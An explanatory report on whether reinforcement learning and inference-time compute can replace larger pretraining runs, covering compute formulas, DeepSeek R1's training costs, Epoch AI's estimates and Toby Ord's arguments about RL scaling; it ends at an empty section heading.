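# Whether reinforcement learning and inference compute can replace larger pretraining runs

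## Three ways to spend compute on a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training the model on specialised chips. Compute is the amount of calculation those chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and the totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

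A developer can spend compute on a language model through pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. Pretraining comes first and has traditionally used the most compute. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and other data, and the result is called the base model. In RL, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Inference means running a trained model, whether for users, for the developer's own work or to produce the attempts that RL needs.

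For years, most of the progress came from larger pretraining runs. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, which was trained, mostly by RL, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers have since put much more compute into RL and long answers. Whether these uses of compute can replace still larger pretraining runs now affects where the next chips should go.

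### What the chips do

In pretraining, the chips take a stretch of existing text and predict the next token at every position (the forward pass). They compare these predictions with the actual next tokens, work back through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjust the parameters slightly. Because the text already exists, the chips can process all its positions at once.

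*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out the usual way of estimating the cost. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token and a backward pass about twice as many, which makes 6. The 2 has a simple origin, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, spells out: each token involves one multiplication and one addition for every parameter. Generating text needs only the forward pass. So, roughly:

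training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

generation compute ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper, lists this combination as compute-optimal by one of its methods, meaning that no other split of the compute between model size and text should give a better model. Writing a 1,000-token answer with the trained model takes 2 × 10⁹ × 10³, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP, so 60 million such answers use as much compute as the training run.

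Both formulas leave out attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. The GPT-3 paper put attention at typically under 10% of total compute for the models it analysed, but that share grows with the length of the text, so the formulas are less reliable for very long reasoning. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formulas should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly published parameters, uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters for each token.

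Training and generation differ greatly in how efficiently they use chips, which a count of operations doesn't show. A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, explained that the chips must therefore fetch the parameters from memory for every new token, and that for a single user this takes far longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore run many users' requests together, so that they share each fetch. Pope said the economics can be a thousand times worse without this batching. Even with batching, generation tends to get less arithmetic out of a chip per hour than training does.

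### One step of reinforcement learning

RL combines both kinds of work. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) describes the loop. A controller draws a batch of problems from one or more RL environments, which are task settings with a grader. The current model makes several complete attempts at each problem, called rollouts, which include all the reasoning and any tool use. The grader then scores each rollout. It may be a program that checks an answer or runs tests on code, or another model when a program can't check the result. The software then updates the model's parameters and copies them to the machines that generate text. The next step begins with fresh rollouts because the old ones came from the model before the update.

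Under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, a rollout's score matters only relative to the scores of other rollouts for the same problem. The software subtracts the average score for that problem from each rollout's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the right rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them, which is one reason the difficulty of the problems matters so much in RL.

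Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a small example, with 14 billion parameters. Each step of its RL used 64 problems with 8 rollouts apiece, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI estimated from a graph that rollouts averaged about 10,000 tokens, or about 5 million tokens per step. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) counts 2 operations per parameter per token for generating a rollout and 6 for training on it. (A common variant that also runs a frozen reference copy of the model over each rollout adds another 2.) By that count, each step takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for generation and 4.3 × 10¹⁷ for the update, and all 90 steps take about 5 × 10¹⁹. Epoch AI used a flat factor of 6 operations per parameter per token and estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute used to pretrain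 the model.

R1 used much more compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for about 2 trillion generated tokens, around a fifth of the compute used to pretrain R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3. With 37 billion active parameters, that is about 8 operations per parameter per token, the same as Shen and colleagues' count without a reference model.

People in the field often say that most RL compute goes on generating text. This is usually true of chip time, which is what a developer pays for. It is wrong for operations, at least when the developer trains on every rollout, because the update then takes three times as many as generation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) traces the difference to the order of the work. Generating a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes one after another, whereas the update processes the finished text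 all at once, as in pretraining. Pope suggested to Patel, the podcast's host, that generation might run at about 30% of the efficiency of training. At that rate, generation's 2 operations take as long as 6.7 training operations, slightly more than the update's 6, so generation takes just over half of the step's time.

Measured shares start around there and go much higher. Gholipour and colleagues found 49% of step time in their base workload and 58% with longer chains of thought, and they cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65 to 72%. Response length explains much of the spread. In *History Rhymes* (2025), rollouts took 91% of RL time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when responses could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more.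 *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a similar contrast within a single project. Generation took 37% and 23% of the time for two sizes of model in a low-compute first stage of RL, then 81% and 87% in a second stage with long reasoning.

Part of that time is spent waiting, because in the simplest arrangement the update cannot start until the longest rollout in the batch is done. The rollouts of the larger *CantoneseLLM v2* model averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and took most of the clock time. *History Rhymes* describes a step in which the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. Developers can reduce the idle time by overlapping generation with updating, but the model then trains on rollouts from a slightly outdated version of itself. Such improvements reduce the chip time an RL step needs without any new chips, so today's figure is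 a poor guide to next year's.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more agents

Inference scaling means getting better answers by spending more compute on each task. It takes three main forms, which developers can combine.

The model can reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps, checking them, backtracking and trying again within one continuous text. Generating ten times as many tokens takes at least ten times as much compute. The model generates tokens one at a time, so the user also waits about ten times as long.

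In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same task several times. The attempts can run in parallel, so they take little extra time. The difficulty is picking the right one. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success 65% of the time. A programmer with reliable tests could find a correct attempt in nearly all of those cases, while someone picking at random would still be right only 10% of the time. Researchers call the share of tasks solved in one attempt pass@1, and the share solved at least once in k attempts pass@k. The 65% figure is optimistic because a model tends to fail the same problem in the same way, so real attempts are not independent.

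Multi-agent work divides a task among several running copies of a model, often with one copy that assigns the parts and combines the results. It suits tasks that split well, such as searching many documents. Each copy has to read its instructions and the others' findings as well as write, and reading a token also requires a forward pass, so compute can grow faster than the amount of visible text.

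All of these methods use extra compute for every answer, whereas a training run uses compute once, however many people use the model later. If the small model above wrote 10,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, its inference compute would match its training compute after six million answers instead of sixty million. RL on reasoning tasks also tends to produce models that write more, so a developer who uses less compute on pretraining may be moving part of it to inference.

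### Why the question arose

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's analysis of reasoning models used a factor of about 4. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly four million times as much as the worked example above.

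Developers reached that pace by using more chips, better chips and longer runs, none of which can keep increasing at the same rate forever. The length of training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year, which Epoch AI estimates contributed about a third of the growth. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend reaches that length around 2027. The cost of training rises about 3.5 times a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year, so training compute that grows fivefold a year requires a share of new chips that roughly doubles each year. The leading companies can keep this up while they are still taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth could be limited by growth in total chip production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

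Common projections have money, chips and power limiting growth at around 2030, though *Trends in AI* projects that scale and spending will keep rising through 2030. The question would matter even if growth only slowed. If growth fell from 5 times a year to 2.5, each further tenfold increase would take about 30 months instead of about 17.

The other prompt came earlier, in November 2024, when Hu and Tong's Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (2024) reported that leading laboratories had met delays and disappointing results in trying to produce a model better than GPT-4. The article attributed this to three unnamed people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest advocates of scale, also told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

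A month later, on 13 December, Sutskever went further at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Vancouver. *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024) quotes him as saying, "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." He argued that compute was growing but data was short, because "we have but one internet". The speech was a forecast about the supply of text, and people who quote it as proof that larger runs had already failed confuse it with his November remark. By then he was also running Safe Superintelligence, a company working on an alternative, but that hardly makes him wrong about the data.

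Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had met a cool reception, argued that giant models were missing because companies lacked the chips for a run of the next size and had for the moment found cheaper ways to improve their models. On this account, pretraining had paused and would resume when new data centres opened.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

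People who disagree about whether RL and inference can substitute for pretraining are often answering different questions.

One question is whether a developer with a fixed budget can currently get a given improvement for less money through RL or longer reasoning than through a larger pretraining run. The answer can change quickly. It may be yes while RL budgets are small and no once they have grown a hundredfold. A fair test would compare the two routes at equal total cost, including the cost of the longer answers that users will pay for afterwards.

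Another question is whether RL and inference can be a lasting source of growth once training runs can no longer expand at their old pace. Even if they gave large gains for little compute in 2025, that is weak evidence that they can. RL uses the same chips as pretraining, so its compute can grow faster than the total only until it catches up. After that, as Epoch AI points out, it has to slow to the general rate. Inference has more room to grow, because a developer can use more compute on a hard problem without a larger training run. For growth from RL and inference to last, each further tenfold increase in compute would have to keep bringing a worthwhile gain, or the compute needed for a given gain would have to keep falling.

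The strongest claim is complete replacement, meaning that a smaller base model with enough RL and inference could do everything a larger one could. Nobody can yet drop pretraining altogether. Shen and colleagues note that a language model starting from random parameters would almost never earn a reward, and RL has nothing to learn from when every rollout fails. Developers might still be able to stop making base models bigger, but Pope's guess weighs against this. He would split compute into rough thirds between pretraining, RL and inference, because when uses of compute trade off against each other, their total tends to be lowest when they are about equal. He called this a heuristic and said that he had no inside data on what the laboratories find productive.

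## The view that reasoning models opened a cheaper route to capability

The case for a cheaper route begins with o1's scores. OpenAI's announcement *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems in a single attempt and o1 solved 74%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o scored 51% and o1 scored 77%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th.

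OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving smoothly with more RL and more time to think, and that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. RL needs hard problems and a way to grade the answers, whereas pretraining needs ever more text.

The next model, o3, seemed to support this view. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, from April 2025, reported that large-scale RL followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as the pretraining of the GPT models. OpenAI had increased training compute by another factor of ten. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI's McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to the larger scale of its RL. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that the tenfold increase almost certainly refers to RL compute alone. OpenAI's chart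 shows an early version of o1 scoring about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be hard to believe if that figure included pretraining.

In early 2025 Epoch AI published an essay with the fullest argument for optimism about reasoning models. DeepSeek had apparently spent only about $1 million on R1's RL, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model. R1's accuracy had risen steadily with more RL, so the essay argued that a few more orders of magnitude of RL should bring much better results. It also argued that RL could take a model past human level, which is harder for a model that learns by imitating human text, and that the written reasoning from correct solutions can help train later models. The essay gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove or disprove arbitrary mathematical statements more reliably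 than any top mathematician, given 30 days for each.

The same essay predicted that most of this progress would come in "pure reasoning tasks", where a computer can check the answer with little compute. It also rejected the idea that reasoning models had ended the growth of pretraining. The essay supports the claim that RL was a cost-effective way to improve models in 2025, which is much weaker than the claim that RL can replace larger base models.

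### How much pretraining o1's reasoning was worth

Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI in August 2025, tried to express the bargain as a number. They asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a quantity called the compute-equivalent gain. They first collected the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the compute. Then they took the reasoning model's score and read back along the curve to the compute at which an ordinary GPT model should reach it. Finally, they divided that by the compute used to train the model without reasoning:

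compute-equivalent gain = compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score ÷ training compute of the model without reasoning

On GPQA Diamond, the gain from o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning setting) was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute, which takes about 16 months at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year. Ho and Berg thought that the reasoning models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, so OpenAI probably got this gain with a small fraction of that extra compute.

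They repeated the exercise on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of AIME. The gains were again on the order of 10. They also included o3, although OpenAI may have built it on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Outside OpenAI, they had enough data only for Anthropic's Claude models. The gains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. This comparison assumes that 3.7 is simply 3.5 with reasoning training added, but Anthropic has said only that 3.7 without extended thinking is an "upgraded version" of 3.5.

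Users can switch off Claude 3.7's extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effects of the training and the longer answers. The two contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so a tenfold total gain would mean about a threefold gain from each.

The longer answers cost more to generate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per question. The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, so it leaves out this recurring cost, which rises and falls with the price of tokens.

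Ho and Berg acknowledged the other weaknesses. They had few data points, and some test questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but they attributed the whole improvement to compute. That makes extra pretraining look more productive than it was, so the method may understate the gain from reasoning. For very large gains, the equivalent pretraining run is hypothetical because there isn't enough text for it.

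The estimate is good evidence that the gain on these benchmarks was large, but it does little to show that the gain was 9 rather than, say, 4 or 25.

### What DeepSeek paid for R1

DeepSeek has disclosed far more about its training than most leading developers have. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that training the base model cost about $5.3 million, at $2 per hour of chip time on Nvidia's H800. Each trillion tokens of text took about 180,000 hours, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 2.66 million hours.

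The RL stage was harder to estimate because DeepSeek had not said how many rollouts it used. Epoch AI borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 questions per step and 64 rollouts per question. Over 8,000 steps, with 4,000 tokens per rollout, this came to about 2 trillion tokens and roughly $1 million. Epoch AI said the estimate was about as likely to be too high as too low.

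It was too high. In September 2025, alongside the peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek published a figure of $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this came on top of about $6 million for the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks the cost down:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, trained by RL alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
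| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek built R1-Zero and R1 with about 5.5% of the chip time it had used to pretrain their base model, V3. To train R1-Zero, it gave the base model no worked examples of reasoning and rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

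DeepSeek also disclosed that each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, which is much smaller than the step size Epoch AI had assumed. Over 10,400 steps, that makes 5.3 million rollouts, about a hundredth of Epoch AI's figure. Even if the rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, R1-Zero needed only about 53 billion tokens and 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. This is around half a percent of the compute used to pretrain V3, so the earlier estimate of a fifth was far too high.

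R1-Zero's share of chip time was larger, at 3.8% of pretraining, because RL uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in RL and 15 to 35% in pretraining. R1-Zero's figures suggest a gap close to the widest those ranges allow, or wider.

These costs cover only the final runs and leave out salaries, failed experiments and DeepSeek's earlier trial of the method on a smaller model. The low price also depended on V3, the base model. Epoch AI judged that having a good, cheap and fast base model was most of the difficulty.

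Developers who train on another model's output can use even less compute for RL relative to pretraining. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 after an RL stage that used under 1% as much compute as its base model's pretraining. Nvidia had first trained the model on reasoning written by R1, so this figure is weak evidence of how much compute it takes to build a model better than any existing one.

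### Why the first tenfold increases cost so little

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on RL. "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains," he wrote. Companies were already working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and half a unit on RL, roughly R1-Zero's proportions. It then keeps the same base model and increases RL compute tenfold three times, to 5, 50 and then 500 units.

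| RL compute | Total with pretraining | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.5 | |
| 5 | 105 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 150 | 43% |
| 500 | 600 | 300% |

Making the pretraining run ten times larger would add 900 units, while the first tenfold increase in RL adds 4.5. If both bring a comparable improvement, RL is far more efficient, and it would still be more efficient if its improvement were only a tenth as large. The second tenfold increase in RL adds 45 units, which is still small next to 900. The third adds 450, half as much as the larger pretraining run, and from there the developer has to compare how much each option would improve the model.

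Nobody can repeat the first two steps. Amodei made the same point about R1 in a passage that BGR quotes. He described a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could produce good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained one, and said this would "rapidly cease to be true" as they all spent more.

How long a developer can keep scaling up RL at low cost depends on how much RL compute it started with. OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1. Epoch AI calculated that if the leading developers were near R1's level and increased RL compute tenfold every three to five months, it would probably catch up with the compute used in the largest training runs by 2026. That calculation used the old estimate of R1's RL compute. The newer, smaller estimate would leave DeepSeek room for about one and a half more tenfold increases, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL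 compute o1 used, so the correction may not apply to OpenAI, which was furthest ahead.

Epoch AI also allowed that most of the progress might have come from better data and algorithms rather than compute. If so, reasoning models could keep improving after growth in RL compute slowed, and a tenfold increase in RL compute would achieve less by itself than the early results suggest.

### Gains beyond tasks with checkable answers

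The early results came mainly from mathematics, science questions and programming puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Gains varied even within the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 percentage points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology, possibly because the biology questions depend more on knowing facts and less on long derivations. When OpenAI asked human trainers to compare answers to open-ended prompts, they preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks.

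R1 shows the same pattern. It scored 80% on AIME, compared with 39% for the finished version of V3. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, the score rose from 42% to 49%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it rose from 25% to 30%, but on the Chinese equivalent it fell from 68% to 64%. The comparison slightly understates the effect of RL, because DeepSeek had already trained the finished V3 on reasoning from an earlier R1-type model, as a passage quoted in Willison's *DeepSeek v3* explains.

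Ho and Berg found wider benefits when they compared pairs of models with and without reasoning across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks. Only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. The exceptions included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing.

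The difficulty of checking answers explains only part of this. On AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had probably trained with more compute. The bigger problem, as Ho and Berg acknowledged, is that benchmark designers favour closed questions with clear answers, so benchmarks will make RL look more widely useful than it is in ordinary work.

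Supporters of the cheaper route can reply that developers had not tried much else yet. *DeepSeek-R1* supports them on software engineering, where DeepSeek attributed the small gain to having done little RL because each attempt took so long to evaluate. OpenAI went further and used RL to train o3 and o4-mini to use tools, as Neowin's *OpenAI announces o3 and o4-mini, its most capable models with state-of-the-art reasoning* reports. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on complex real-world tasks. o3 also did much better than o1 on longer software tasks set by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. For its work on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI developed general techniques for training on tasks that are hard to verify.

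If RL works in these areas too, the argument from a small starting base partly applies again. A developer that has already spent heavily on contest mathematics may have spent almost nothing on accounting or on running long software projects, so the first tenfold increase there would be cheap. But starting would cost more than it did in mathematics. A program can check the answer to an AIME problem almost instantly, whereas an attempt at professional work may occupy chips, software and sometimes a human grader for hours before it can be scored. The early Epoch AI essay predicted that professional work such as video editing would lag well behind mathematics for this reason. The results for o3 show that RL could improve tool use and practical work by 2025, but OpenAI did not publish the cost.

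## The view that the cheap gains are nearly spent

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that RL looked cheap only because developers started with almost no RL compute, and that most of the improvement came from longer answers. He thinks developers can afford perhaps one or two more tenfold increases in RL compute. After that, he expects better results from more compute to come mainly from inference, which adds to the cost of every answer.

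### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

Ho and Berg attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain about equally to its training and its longer answers. Some of the gain they attributed to training also came from length, because the model wrote longer answers than its predecessor even with extended thinking switched off.

Ord used the same data to separate the two. He plotted Claude 3.7's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a straight line through the points. From the line he read what 3.7 would score with answers as short as those of its predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Sonnet 3.6). Whatever 3.7 gained at that length he credited to RL, and the rest to longer reasoning. In percentage points:

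| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Longer reasoning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. Ord grants that a straight line can't be right for scores near 0% or 100%, but with S-shaped curves, longer reasoning still accounted for the larger share of the gain. His figures come from one pair of models, and he assumes, as Ho and Berg do, that 3.7 is the older model with reasoning training added. If Anthropic improved the base model too, RL contributed even less at equal length.

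These shares can understate RL's contribution, because the extra tokens helped Claude 3.7 only once RL had taught it to use them. If the older model had written 30 times as much, it would probably have gained far less, and by that comparison most of the 34 points on MATH would be due to RL. In the forum discussion of *How well does RL scale*, the first version of Ord's argument, a commenter asked whether Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model if given 100 times the inference compute. Ord answered that he had always said RL makes longer reasoning useful, and that his point was that the developer pays for RL at training time and then has to pay for the long answers as well. He is right about the cost, but that doesn't make RL's contribution small.

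### What the o1 and o3 charts imply

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of its AIME score, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. Each covers about a hundredfold range. Over that range, Ord reads a rise from about 20% to 80% for inference and from about 33% to 66% for RL. A tenfold increase in inference was therefore worth about 30 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in RL about 16. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain:

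increase in RL compute = (equivalent increase in inference compute)²

By this rule, 10 times more RL is worth about 3 times more inference, and 10,000 times more RL is worth 100 times more inference.

The chart from o3's launch shows a similar slope, with the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. Without Ord's rounding, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,000 times more RL compute on the o1 chart and about 7,000 times more on the o3 chart. These estimates agree well for such sparse data, although both charts come from one company and use versions of the same exam.

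Ord's other checks are weaker. o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for a model with ten times the RL compute. But o3 may have had a newer base model, in which case some of the improvement could have come from that instead of RL. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but he had no independent figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so this result can't confirm the rule.

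The inference slope has wider support. Ord finds the same rise in scores from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference for Claude 3.7 on a practice AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. He notes that some models level off before 80% on some benchmarks.

Ord compares RL with pretraining using an estimate from earlier research that 100 times more training compute is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference compute. He squares the 1,000 and thinks a developer would need a million times more RL compute to match one step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each of those steps took about 100 times more pretraining compute. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and Ord calculates that a millionfold increase from there would take a million data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity production.

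Ord calls this conversion an educated guess, and small changes in its inputs change the result enormously. It in effect cubes the increase in pretraining, so a GPT-sized step that takes 100 times more pretraining would take a million times more RL. One commenter on the forum version guessed that the right power was 1.5 to 2. The same step would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, which is still a large increase, but a far less extreme one.

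### The cost of the next tenfold increase

The first tenfold increases in RL took little extra compute because developers started with so little RL. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes total training compute 5.5 times as large. By Ord's rule, that increase brings no more benefit than each earlier one did.

His exchange rates also allow an estimate of what the extra compute would have achieved in pretraining. The table below sets pretraining at 1 unit of compute, and its last two columns show the increase in inference compute that would match each gain.

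| RL compute | Total training compute | Gain from the extra RL | Gain from as much extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 3.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 3.2 times | 32 times |

RL has a large advantage over larger pretraining runs at first, then a small one, and then a tenfold disadvantage. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total cost by about a million.

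Taken literally, though, his numbers don't imply that RL should stop growing. If the gains from RL and pretraining multiply, the combined gain is proportional to

(RL compute)^0.5 × (pretraining compute)^1.5

The best split of a fixed training budget is then a quarter for RL and three-quarters for pretraining, whatever the budget's size, so RL would keep growing in proportion to the budget. This assumes that RL and pretraining teach the same things, which is only partly true. Another commenter on the forum version argued that most of the compute might still go to RL, because models can't learn some skills from existing text.

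In a May 2025 forecast for Epoch AI, Josh You had predicted a similar turning point without using Ord's slopes. He expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and then to grow more slowly, by about 4 times a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. He thought progress in reasoning models might also slow once RL caught up.

In July 2025, within two months of You's forecast, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart suggesting that the model's RL had used about as much compute as its pretraining. Ord judged in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close. Those three companies disclose too little about their RL compute for outsiders to tell when they reach it, so You's forecast looks right about the direction and, for xAI, slightly too slow.

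Ord also doubts that inference can take over as the main source of growth. He pointed out in the forum discussion that selling more answers doesn't help a company recover a cost it incurs on every answer. Many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI. If an improvement the size of a GPT generation needs 1,000 times more inference, the same use would cost about $1,000 a day, and Ord thinks most people would pay no more than about $10. Inference per question could then rise tenfold, and after that only as fast as efficiency improved. A commenter replied that customers will pay much more for a model that can finish longer and more valuable tasks. That seems right for software companies but doubtful for most people with a $20 subscription.

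### How much a model can learn from a reward

Ord's earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), offers an explanation for why RL would scale so poorly. The essay, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also published, compares how many bits of information a model can learn from during training. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

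In pretraining, the model gets something to learn from at every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of the run. In RL with a pass-or-fail grade, the model gets a single grade for a whole rollout. If its chance of success is p, the grade carries, on average,

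information per rollout = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.5 when it succeeds 10% of the time, and less than 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For an agent that works through a million tokens before it gets a grade, the gap is a factor of about 3 million.

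A bit of reward can improve a model's contest mathematics far more than an average bit of text. The 5.3 million rollouts used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero could supply only about 5.3 million bits of pass-or-fail information. At 3 bits per token, the pretraining of its base model supplied about 44 trillion bits, some 8 million times as much. Yet the RL raised the model's AIME score fivefold, probably because the base model already had most of the necessary knowledge and needed to learn which approaches work.

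Ord acknowledges that whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly matters. Graders can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit of information. His best guess is that RL's lack of information limits the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. Google DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Ord expects RL to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared with each larger GPT model. R1 fits this pattern, with large gains in mathematics and small or negative gains in factual recall.

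A commenter on the forum version pointed out a mathematical problem with using the argument to explain the slopes. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift sideways but keep the same slope. The curve flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. Ord agreed that his explanation did not quite fit and suggested that rollout length might be the missing factor.

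During R1-Zero's training, the average rollout grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. When compute per step rises in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, multiplying compute by a given factor raises the score half as much as it would with rollouts of constant length. Ord said he wasn't sure of the derivation. The commenter agreed with the calculation and found it hopeful, because developers can try to control the length of rollouts.

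### Epoch AI's reply

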